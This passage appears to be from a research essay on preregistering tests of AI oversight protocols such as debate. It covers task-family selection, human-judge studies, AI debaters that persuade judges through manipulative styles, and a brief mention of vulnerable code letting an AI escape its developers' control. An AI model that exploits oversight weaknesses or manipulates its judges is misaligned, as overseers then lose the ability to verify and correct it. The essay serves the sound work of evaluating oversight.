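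Set-up checks can also be abused, because a protocol can't fail if the team has an unlimited right to declare families unsuitable. Suppose a protocol's average gain is zero, but its gain varies across families with a standard deviation of five points, as in the earlier worked model. If the team excludes every family with a negative gain as unsuitable, the remaining families will show an average gain of about four points. The team can always find a reason to exclude a family, because every family is unusual in some way.

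Using consultancy as both a set-up check and the baseline biases the comparison, because keeping only the task families where consultancy does badly selects those where it is easiest to beat. A second baseline, such as the judge alone, reduces this bias.

Finally, the team has to run the checks it registers. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models leave out medically important information, included a plan to revise its scoring prompt if the scores agreed too little with physicians' scores. The researchers never ran this check, and only seven of the 100 responses that physicians reviewed had received the relevant scores. To their credit, they disclosed this in a table comparing each registered test with what they did.

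### A complete commitment

The following plan is invented, but a team could use something like it. The team has developed a debate protocol on short stories and school mathematics and wants to claim that it also helps on other subjects. In the protocol, a strong model answers a question and defends its answer, a copy of that model critiques the answer and says whether it is right, and a weaker model judges.

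| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Families | Contract law, program behaviour, statistics and medicine. Reserves, in this order: tax rules, chemistry. |
| Questions | 1,000 two-option questions per family, drawn at random: 500 that the strong model gets right alone and 500 that it gets wrong. The judge sees everything the debaters see. |
| Models and prompts | Exact versions, settings and full prompts attached. |
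| Permitted adaptation | The name of the subject in the prompt, and nothing else. |
| Debate format | One opening and one reply each, up to 150 words per turn. |
| Judge | One verdict per question, with the order of the answers randomized. |
| Baselines | The judge alone, and open consultancy. Both get the same token budget as debate. |
| Metric | Judge accuracy. The gain is measured from whichever baseline scores higher in that family. |
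| Exclusions | None. An unreadable verdict gets one rerun with the same settings, then counts as wrong. |
| Pilot history | 14 debate prompts, 14 baseline prompts and three judge models, all tried on the two development families. |
| Set-up checks, on 200 randomly drawn extra questions per family | The strong model is at least 10 points more accurate than the judge. The judge alone scores below 85%. The judge accepts at least 30% of the strong model's wrong answers in open consultancy. Experts agree with at least 95% of the answer key. |
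| Unsuitable families | The next reserve replaces a family that does not pass, and the team publishes the scores for every check. If fewer than four of the six pass, the protocol remains untested. No family can be removed after the first debate. |
| Smallest gain that matters | 3 points, averaged over the four families with equal weight. |
| Success | The 95% interval for the average gain is entirely above 3 points, and no family is harmed. A family is harmed if the interval for its gain is entirely below zero. |
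| Failure | The interval for the average is entirely below 3 points, or any family is harmed. |
| Inconclusive | Anything else. |

Half the strong model's answers are wrong, so a judge that approves everything scores 50% and plain accuracy is a fair metric. The wrong answers are honest mistakes, which avoids the problem of models that lie badly, but the test therefore can't show how the protocol handles a model that deceives on purpose. Measuring debate's gain from the higher of the two baselines tends to understate it slightly, because the higher of two noisy scores is usually a little too high.

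Now suppose that all four families pass the set-up checks and the results are as follows:

| Family | Judge alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 58% | 61% | 70% | +9 | +6 to +12 |
| Program behaviour | 55% | 57% | 68% | +11 | +8 to +14 |
| Statistics | 60% | 59% | 67% | +7 | +4 to +10 |
| Medicine | 62% | 57% | 56% | −6 | −9 to −3 |
| Average | | | | +5.3 | +3.7 to +6.8 |

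The intervals assume that, for about a quarter of the questions, debate changes whether the judge's answer is correct. They account for uncertainty from sampling the questions but not from choosing the task families.

The average gain cleared the threshold, but the protocol failed because it made the judge worse at medicine. The team can still report that debate helped in three families out of four, but it can't claim that the protocol passed. It also can't argue that medicine was a bad test because the judge already knew too much about it, since the judge's score of 62% was well under the 85% limit the team had chosen.

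### Average, every family or worst family

The protocol would have passed under a rule that considered only the average. That rule might be reasonable for a company that uses one protocol for many low-stakes tasks in roughly equal amounts, because gains on contracts can make up for losses elsewhere. It is a poor rule if people will rely on the protocol for medical questions.

A stricter plan could have required a gain of at least three points in every family. This suits a claim that the protocol works on any subject of a certain kind, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the team adds families. Suppose the true gain is five points everywhere. Each family's measured gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a good protocol will sometimes fall short by chance:

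| Rule | Chance of passing, four families | Chance of passing, eight families |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the average entirely above 3 points | 72% | 95% |
| Measured gain of at least 3 points in every family | 65% | 42% |

Testing on more families makes the average more precise, but it also makes a good protocol more likely to fail under the rule that it must pass on every family. A team working under that rule would have a reason to test on as few families as possible.

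A worst-family rule scores a protocol by its lowest gain, which here is −6. A protocol that gained two points in every family would score higher than this one, despite having a much lower average. Measurement noise also tends to lower the score, and more so when there are more families. If the true gain is five points in every family, the lowest of four measured gains will average about 3.4, and the lowest of eight about 2.7. Worst-family scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of families.

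Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want future work to look at worst cases among individual questions as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI escape its developers' control. A failure rule based on each family's accuracy would miss such a case, because one disastrous verdict hardly changes that accuracy.

The invented plan judges a protocol by its average result across families and also fails it for demonstrated harm. This avoids failing a good protocol over a slightly disappointing result in one family, but a protocol can still pass if the harm it does is too small for 1,000 questions to detect.

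### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Suppose the team looks for the cause of the failure in medicine and finds that the critic distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge in the three successful families, but slightly worse in medicine. This fits the condition that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found after the fact.

It could still be a coincidence. A property that has nothing to do with debate has a one in four chance of being lowest in medicine. If the team looks through ten unrelated properties, such as the length of the questions or the age of the dataset, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them is lowest in medicine. The explanation is worth reporting as exploratory, but it doesn't change the verdict.

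To test the explanation, the team needs new families and a new plan. The team would measure the critic and the unaided judge on a few hundred questions from each family, publish the results, and only then run the debates. It might predict that debate will gain at least three points wherever the critic leads the judge by five points or more, and less than three wherever the critic leads by one point or less. Either a large gain in a family where the critic has no lead or no gain in one where its lead is large would count against the explanation.

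The plan must specify that "gap" means the critic's lead over the judge, not the strong model's advantage at checking solutions over writing them. The strong model had that advantage in all five original pairings, so it would have predicted success even in the two where debate did not help.

The other part of the condition is whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The team can observe this only during debates, so it would need practice debates on questions outside the test. It would also need some cases where only one part of the condition holds, which the original pairings lacked.

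A team could check beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and run debates only on subjects where it is. This would be sensible for a team that wants to use debate, but it narrows the claim from "debate helps on new subjects" to "debate helps on new subjects where the critic is better than the judge". It would also leave the explanation untested, because the team would never see what happens when the critic has no lead.

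## What has preregistration changed where it has been used?

Preregistered tests of oversight protocols are still rare. The fullest example is *Confirmation bias*, in which Recchia and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with human judges and reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' more encouraging data. Seven of their eleven preregistered predictions failed.

### Study 1: a helper that is right three times out of four

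Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who know little about a subject can do better with a model's help than the model does alone. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model was GPT-3.5. The researchers arranged the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, but told participants only that it was right most of the time.

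Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for about seven minutes per question, and then gave new probabilities. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This amounts to a debate without replies.

The researchers had registered eight predictions:

| Prediction | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After talking to the model, people give the right answer a higher probability | 52% → 75% | Yes |
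| 2. Their accuracy rises | 55% → 71% | Yes |
| 3. They end up more accurate than the model alone | 71% against 75% (p = 0.007) | No, they did worse |
| 4. They move towards the model's answer | 53% → 81% | Yes |
| 5. They move less when that answer is wrong | 0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds (p = 0.02) | Yes |
| 6. The two arguments add to the rise in probability | p = 0.38 | No |
| 7. The two arguments add to the rise in accuracy | p = 0.43 | No |
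| 8. The two arguments help people tell when to follow the model | p = 0.48 | No |

The log-odds in the fifth row mean that someone who started at 50% would typically move to 69% when the model was wrong and to 82% when it was right.

Three of the four successful predictions provide little evidence about oversight. A person who believed everything the model said without checking it would also have given right answers a higher probability, become more accurate and moved towards the model's answer. Prediction 5 does require some checking, but that result is hard to interpret because the model sometimes switched to the right answer during the conversation.

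Prediction 3 is the one that tests oversight, and the result was significantly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A team free to choose its comparison afterwards could have truthfully reported that talking to the model raised accuracy by 16 points.

Participants did worse than if they had always followed the model's original answer, which would have scored 576 out of 768. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they missed roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that the model had switched to the right answer by itself in 20 of them. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it would not work on a model that lies consistently.

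### The gain that nobody had predicted

The most encouraging result for debate was not preregistered. When the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues mention this in their abstract and label it as exploratory in the results. It agrees with an earlier finding by Kenton and colleagues that AI judges were better at noticing the strong model's errors when they had a debate to read.

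There are reasons to be careful with this finding, though. Prediction 8, the registered prediction closest to it, failed. The arguments also seem to have made people generally more sceptical. Someone starting at 50% would typically have moved to 74% in favour of the model's answer with the arguments, and to 83% without them. General scepticism helps when the model is wrong, even if the arguments contain no useful information about the question. The group with the arguments also did worse (p = 0.006) on a registered check of calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities matched their results.

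The arguments may still have been useful even though prediction 7 failed. People who read them ended at 73% and the others at 69%. If we treat all the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the four-point gap runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

The shorter version that Recchia and colleagues published at the AAAI conference omits the eight predictions. It reports that the group without arguments was significantly less accurate than the model (p = 0.003) and that the group with arguments was not (p = 0.37). A direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference, but a reader who saw only the comparisons with the model could easily infer that the arguments closed the gap. Readers can check this in the extended version, which lists every prediction with its result.

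The departures from the plan were small. Recchia and colleagues corrected an error in how their statistical models grouped participants. Some of the planned models then failed to converge, so they also reported simpler ones. They had also wanted to recruit people who had already taken a reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine. Too few of these people came back, so they opened the study to other British users of the recruitment site, as the plan had allowed.

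### Study 2: twenty minutes of research per question

The first study was a weak test of oversight because its participants were casual and had only seven minutes and no outside sources. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. The topics were nearly the same, except that surgery replaced medicine and Lojban translation replaced Lojban grammar. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

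There were three registered predictions this time, all saying in different ways that the lists would help. None held. The table gives the main result, and what happens to it if one splits the data by recruitment wave:

| Accuracy | With lists | Without lists | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (registered analysis) | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave, 67 people | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave, 39 people | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

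This null result is more informative than the one in Study 1. The figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points, which largely rules out a worthwhile benefit.

The plan made the pooled row the main result. Without it, a team could have led with the first wave and announced that AI guidance harms human judges. After that wave, the researchers decided that their instructions and incentives weren't good enough. In the second wave, they paid $15 for each correct answer and no longer made people use the full 20 minutes. They disclose that the new incentives departed from the plan. The harm may have disappeared because of these changes or by chance.

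A plan also has to specify which analysis is the main one, or a team could choose between them after seeing the results. Recchia and colleagues registered two tests of whether the lists affected how far people moved towards the right answer. The primary test gave p = 0.09, and the secondary one, a more elaborate model, gave p = 0.010 in the direction of harm. The secondary model allows for differences in where people start but not in how much they improve, so its p-value is probably too small.

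The confirmation bias finding in the paper's title is exploratory. After researching the questions, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

This is worrying, but the cause may be that the wrong answers were hard to refute in 20 minutes, rather than confirmation bias. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. To separate the two explanations, one would compare these participants' results on the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong with those of people who researched the same questions without seeing its answer. Outside the registered plan, the researchers also recruited ten people who worked without AI. They scored 73% overall, about the same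 as everyone else, and the two best outscored all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but a larger group of this kind would be worth registering next time.

### Why the earlier result looked better

Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages people sent before answering. On the MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. The gap was wider, 3.6 against 5.8, in a replication that Bowman and colleagues ran with a stronger model. There was no such pattern on the QuALITY stories.

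Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If cross-examining the model had made participants accurate, one might expect longer conversations to produce more accurate answers.

This could account for the whole gain. Participants alone scored 57%, which is what people would score on four-option questions if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they kept those 43% and adopted the model's answer everywhere else, the model would have to be right on only 56% of the remaining questions for the pair to reach the observed 75%. The model scored 66% overall, so 56% on the questions that people found hard is quite plausible.

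This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows, so it is no basis for supervising a stronger system.

However, the message counts are weak evidence for it. Hard questions probably lead both to longer conversations and to more wrong answers, so the same pattern would appear even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where people had no time to read the story. The reanalysis gives a reason to doubt the MMLU result but doesn't refute it.

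### Was it the registration or the choice of topics?

Recchia and colleagues changed two things at once from the earlier study, registering their predictions and moving to subjects that participants knew almost nothing about.

The change in subject matter probably affected the result more than preregistration did. People scored only 55% before they talked to the model, barely above guessing, so they had little knowledge to add. A carefully preregistered repeat of the MMLU experiment might well have found the same gain as Bowman and colleagues, because preregistration doesn't change what participants already know.

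The new topics also make Study 1 close to a test on held-out task families. Bowman and colleagues had collected the tactics that participants found useful on MMLU and QuALITY, such as asking for specific facts first, or resetting the conversation and asking again. Recchia and colleagues gave these tactics to everyone in Study 1, but participants still did worse on law, medicine and Lojban than the model did alone. The model and the participants had changed too, so this result can't be attributed to the new topics alone.

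The choice of task families was not demanding, though. The researchers tried GPT-3.5 on various subjects and kept four in which it scored about 75%. This was a sensible way to keep the helper's reliability constant, but the results therefore describe subjects where the model is moderately good. Every question also had two options, and both studies used almost the same four subjects.

Registration mostly helped readers interpret the results. It committed the team to comparing assisted people with the model alone, kept the encouraging result about wrong answers separate from the predictions, and set the pooled analysis for Study 2 in advance. The team might have reported all of this honestly without registration, but readers would have had to trust that it had.

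Setting a threshold in advance was useful in one small case. The researchers had promised a reward to participants whose way of questioning the model raised accuracy from 75% to 85% when GPT-3.5 imitated it on 72 new questions. The best of the 192 reached 84.9%, which missed the threshold but would have been tempting to round up. That score was also probably partly due to luck, since it was the best of so many attempts.

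### Other registered oversight experiments

A registered prediction can also succeed. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side, which did not always have the right suspect, argued manipulatively by exploiting first impressions, slipping in logical fallacies, using jargon, or talking at length. The main prediction was that judges would shift towards the manipulative side, and they did, by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

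The effects of the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, and Liu and colleagues don't name one as the most effective. They had screened the manipulations in advance, keeping only those that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point estimate is for manipulations that passed this screening.

They list their departures from the plan in an appendix. Two matter:

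- They excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute, a rule that was not in the plan. This rule and a check on whether people had understood the story removed 31 of 400 participants.
- They dropped a registered hypothesis that human and AI judges would differ. They have the data but did not analyse them, partly because they had found that manipulations chosen with AI judges also moved people.

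The second decision depended on the results, which is the kind of choice registration should expose. The decision was forgivable, and nobody outside the team would have known about it without the plan.

The most striking numbers in the study fall outside its registered hypotheses. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the two stories where the true side spoke first may just have been easier to solve.

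*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a series of preregistered studies in which a model from one company checks the work of a model from another. Five hypotheses failed by Dong's own rules. In one study, the auditing model read each program up to eight times, and the share of faulty programs it flagged at least once rose from 10.7% to 30.0%. It also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point. The eighth reading added 1.93 points, so Dong reports diminishing returns but no plateau. Without the preset threshold, choosing between those two descriptions would have been a matter of judgment.

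The same series shows how a researcher can use registration when revising a test. Over eight readings of scientific programs, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then registered a second run with a reworded task, and that share fell to 36.0%. The share of faulty programs caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Because Dong had already seen the first result, the second registration does not prove that the new wording would work elsewhere, but it does make the order of events public. Dong also identifies the project's two unregistered analyses.

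A preregistered plan can also limit what a team may conclude. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways for people to control an AI agent, such as approving each action or writing rules beforehand. It found no significant difference in how well the methods got necessary actions done, but the researchers declined to call them equivalent because they had not registered how small a difference would count as equivalent. Many papers treat "no significant difference" as "no difference".

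In Carro and colleagues' study of human and AI judges, the highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from pooling individual judgments into weighted group votes. Carro and colleagues got this figure by regrouping answers they had already collected. People can be grouped and their votes weighted in many ways, so the figure is stronger evidence if the researchers chose this method before seeing the answers.

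### What happened in medicine and psychology

Oversight research has too few registered studies to compare with unregistered ones. Medicine and psychology have enough, and the differences found there range from dramatic to disappointingly small.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance.

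Psychology also had good reason to try preregistration. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, with effects about half as large.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

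The evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results is more mixed than Vaccaro's summary suggests. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered studies had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects. The preregistered studies did tend to have larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated the sample size they needed in advance.

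The two psychology results are compatible. With a Registered Report, the journal commits to publication before anyone knows the outcome, so null results don't go unpublished. Ordinary preregistration involves no such commitment, and nobody has to approve the plan. If this difference explains the results, much of the benefit comes from the journal's commitment, and an oversight team that only uploads a plan should expect less benefit.

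Teams also stray from plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one undisclosed departure, most often in the sample size, exclusions or statistical analysis. By that standard, the appendices of Recchia and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are unusually open about departures.

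None of these comparisons is randomized, and each has an obvious alternative explanation. Heart treatment improved over the decades, so a new drug in 2005 was competing with better existing care than one in 1975. Registered Reports include many replications, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Van den Akker and colleagues matched studies by topic, but researchers who preregister may still differ from those who don't. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to dismiss, but we can't use it to estimate how registration would affect oversight research.

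### Machine learning has barely tried it

Two workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tried a format similar to Registered Reports in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals without results, reviewers judged them, and the researchers ran the experiments afterwards. The workshops showed that the format can work in machine learning, but without a comparison group, they can't show that it made the results more reliable. Hofman and colleagues' 2023 work on predictive modelling proposed a preregistration template and explored it in a qualitative study with machine-learning researchers, so it can't show this either.

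*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration. It argues that they should, but concedes that publishers and reviewers would have to agree. Evidence from psychology suggests that venues wanting a large effect would do better to accept papers before the results are in.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Vaccaro argues that researchers need preregistration more when experiments are cheap, because they can keep trying until something works. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, find it hard to see the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro compares such experiments to reviews that pool published studies. Reanalysing old papers is also nearly free, yet registries for these reviews now have wide support because there are so many ways to choose which papers to include.

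Vaccaro's argument is stronger, although cheap experiments have the advantage that critics can repeat them on new questions. But oversight experiments with human judges aren't cheap. The basic pay in Recchia and colleagues' second study came to about $90,000.

A team could also run its experiment first and write the plan afterwards, since a time stamp shows only when the team uploaded the plan. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that they haven't started collecting data, and Vaccaro accepts that dishonest ones can lie. The hope is that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if the team also has to share its raw outputs. This weakness is bigger for AI judges than for human ones, because a study with people leaves dated traces elsewhere, such as payments and ethics approvals, while a run on a team's own computers may leave none that an outsider can see.

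Vaccaro argues that published code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show the prompts and models that the team tried and abandoned. This is a reply to machine-learning researchers, who sometimes say that anyone can check their results because they publish their code. Busy reviewers are also unlikely to look for alternatives, whereas the team already knows what it tried.

Finally, the oversight experiments so far don't support the worry that plans discourage exploration. The finding that gave *Confirmation bias* its title was exploratory, and so was the benefit of reading both arguments when the model was wrong. Vaccaro argues that researchers can report unplanned findings as long as they label them as exploratory, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if it survives a registered follow-up. The practical drawbacks are that planning takes time and plans can contain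 mistakes, like the faulty statistical models in Study 1. Vaccaro concedes that a strict plan can force researchers to report an analysis they no longer believe in, and would let them depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

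## Who should choose the test tasks, and when?

A team can preregister every detail of a test and still pick task families that suit its protocol. The invented debate protocol failed its test because of medicine, a family the team chose itself. It might have passed if the team had picked tax rules instead.

### How much the choice can matter

Psychologists have measured how much a result depends on who designs the experiment. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy et al., 2020), 15 research teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition (thinking that people aren't aware of). More than 15,000 participants each completed one randomly assigned study per hypothesis. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

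Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, used more teams to study a single question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs and drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In one design, people reported their own scores on a puzzle, and cheating was measured by how much they exaggerated. In another, participants decided after a contest how much of a small sum to give to charity. About 400 people took part in each design.

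On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. At the usual 5% level, seven designs showed a harmful effect, two showed a beneficial one and 36 showed nothing detectable. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about three designs in ten have a true effect in the opposite direction from the average. (For four of Landy and colleagues' hypotheses, the same measure of spread averaged about 0.4.)

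Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this. Huber and colleagues calculate that even a very large study using one randomly chosen design would leave a 95% interval from −0.415 to 0.246.

Expert judgment didn't help much either. Each team rated ten other designs for quality before the data came in, and the ratings explained almost none of the differences in results. Three obvious features of the designs, such as whether winning the competition paid money, explained only about 6% of the variation. So a panel that picked the "best" design would still have got a result specific to that design.

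These numbers come from experiments on human behaviour and don't transfer to oversight protocols. But "does debate help judges?" is about as broad a question as "does competition affect moral behaviour?", and researchers have about as much freedom in choosing how to test it.

### Four ways of choosing

| Who chooses, and when | Bias removed | Bias left | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors set families aside at the start | Authors can't adjust the protocol in response to results on these families. | Authors know the families while they design the protocol, and may have picked easy ones. | The protocol works on some families that its authors didn't use for tuning. |
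| Authors choose after freezing the protocol | Authors can't build the protocol around families that nobody has chosen yet. | Authors know the protocol's strengths and can pick families to match. | The protocol works on some new families that its authors selected. |
| An outsider draws at random from a listed pool | Nobody can favour or avoid a family within the pool. | Whoever wrote the list decided what could come up. | The protocol works, on average, across the kinds of task on the list. |
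| An outsider picks families it expects to be hard | Authors can't steer the test away from weak points. | The result depends on the outsider's beliefs and motives. | The protocol survived a deliberate attempt to make it fail. |

Setting task families aside early is easy, and it works well if the protocol's designers don't use them during development. But knowing about a family can influence a design even without test results. A team that has set aside contract law might never run a debate on a contract, yet still give its debaters more space because contracts are long. Contract law is then a poorer stand-in for subjects the team never thought about.

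Choosing the test tasks after the protocol is frozen keeps the authors from tuning the protocol to them, but by then the authors know a lot about when it works. If their pilots went well whenever the debaters could quote a document, they may in good faith pick tasks about medical records and insurance policies, which debaters can also quote. They might also try six families and announce only four. The choice therefore needs a rule, written before the freeze, that leaves the authors nothing to decide afterwards.

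A random draw is such a rule, and it hardly needs an outsider, since the authors can use a public lottery number. Compiling the list to draw from is harder, because if the authors write it, it may contain only subjects where debate tends to work. Huber and colleagues' procedure suggests an alternative, in which organizers invite outside groups to propose one task family each, screen the proposals against published conditions, and, once the protocol is frozen, draw from those that qualify.

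Some families would still drop out after the draw, as five of the 50 teams did in Huber and colleagues' project. In an oversight test, the experts might not deliver an answer key, or a family might fail its set-up checks. If this happens more often with difficult subjects, the remaining families will be easier on average than the full list. The organizers should therefore publish which families dropped out and why.

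### Hard choices can't give an average

Suppose a debate protocol helps on 16 of 20 task families. If an outsider who can tell where debate will struggle picks the other four for the test, the protocol will fail on all of them, and so would a protocol that helps on none of the 20. The test therefore can't distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of zero. If the four families were drawn at random, the first protocol would succeed on about three.

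A pass is more informative, but how much more depends on the outsider's skill. If the outsider picked the four hardest families, a protocol that passes on all four should also pass on the other 16. If the outsider's guesses are no better than chance, a protocol that fails on four of the 20 families would still pass on all four picks 38% of the time.

The organizers can check whether the outsider is good at picking hard families by adding a few randomly drawn ones to the test. If the protocol gains as much on the outsider's picks as on the random families, the outsider probably couldn't tell which families were hard, and passing on those picks shouldn't count for more than passing on random ones.

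It is also possible to oversample hard families and still recover an average, provided that the draw uses known probabilities. Say the outsider labels five of the 20 families as hard, and the organizers draw three of those and three of the other 15. The protocol succeeds on one of the hard families and on all three of the others. The raw success rate is 4/6, or 67%. Weighting each group by its share of the list gives:

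(5/20 × 1/3) + (15/20 × 3/3) = 83%

Three families per group is far too few for a precise figure, but the calculation isn't biased towards the hard families. Hand-picking doesn't allow this correction because the probability of choosing each family is unknown.

Deliberately choosing hard task families is still worthwhile. A team may care more about where a protocol fails than about its average performance, especially if the supervised system might look for weak points. Designers also learn what to work on from one clear failure on a hard family. But these results should not be used to support any claim about how often the protocol works.

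### Contests in which outsiders supply the tasks

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have used tasks supplied by outsiders since 1994, in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes it, laboratories that have measured a protein's structure tell the organizers before making it public. The organizers release the protein's sequence, the chain of building blocks that make it up, and research groups submit predicted structures. Independent assessors then score the predictions without knowing who made them.

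CASP usually allows only two weeks to submit predictions for targets open to all groups, and 72 hours for those reserved for servers, which predict automatically. In the 2024 round, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, 56 groups from 15 countries suggested 103 structures as targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* counts 110 competing research groups and more than 128,000 submissions.

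The laboratories choose their proteins for their own scientific reasons, and entrants can't look up a structure that nobody has published. This presumably helped make AlphaFold2's success in the 2020 round so convincing. The targets are not a random sample of proteins, though, because somebody had to want to study each one and be willing to share it. Human experts can also adapt their approach to each target during the two weeks, so only the automatic servers resemble a frozen protocol.

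In the AutoML challenges, a series of contests for programs that build predictive models without human help, entrants submitted code instead of predictions. The organizers ran the code, within a time limit, on datasets that the entrants had never seen. In other stages of the first challenge, entrants could tune their methods by hand to the same datasets, so the results with and without manual tuning could be compared.

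First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, combines unpublished answers with submitted code. It did not start out that way. In February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems and let anyone try them. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done without human guidance. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter second round:

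1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.
2. The contributors tried several leading models on their problems, through a service set up so that the providers would not retain the questions. Two candidate problems dropped out, and the models solved none of the ten that went into the test.
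3. Three academic teams submitted code, and OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organizers ran all four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
4. The organizers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and two or three expert referees graded each solution.

At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The ten were harder than a random sample would have been, because the organizers wanted problems that no standard approach would solve and used the preliminary tests to screen for them. The result therefore doesn't mean that AI can solve 70% of research problems.

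Fresh problems also make it hard to compare rounds. First Proof (2026) reports that in October its best entrant, a system called ProofCouncil, solved nine problems out of ten, two more than in June. ProofCouncil was using a newer model, but the problems were also new and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. To separate the effect of the model from that of the problems, the organizers could run the June version of the system on the October problems.

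### What an oversight contest would need

CASP entrants submit finished predictions, which assessors can compare with measured structures. An oversight protocol can't be tested without a strong model to supervise, a judge and a set of questions, so the organizers would have to provide all three. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, comes with a library in which each protocol is code that anyone can run with any models and any set of questions with known answers, so an outside group could run a submitted protocol without rebuilding it.

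Human judges are harder to supply than code. The organizers must know the task family before recruiting them, because the judges must not be experts in it. Each protocol also needs its own judgments, because someone who has heard a debate about a question can't judge it afresh under a different protocol. Recchia and colleagues paid about $90,000 for some 5,100 judgments in their second study, or roughly $18 each. At that rate, comparing three protocols on 200 questions from each of four families would cost about $42,000, before paying any experts.

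The experts who write the answer key will also make mistakes. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of them. In an oversight test, a protocol that leads the judge to the correct answer loses credit if the answer key is wrong. The organizers could reduce this problem by asking experts to re-examine disputed questions after the judges give their verdicts, without telling the experts which protocol produced which verdict.

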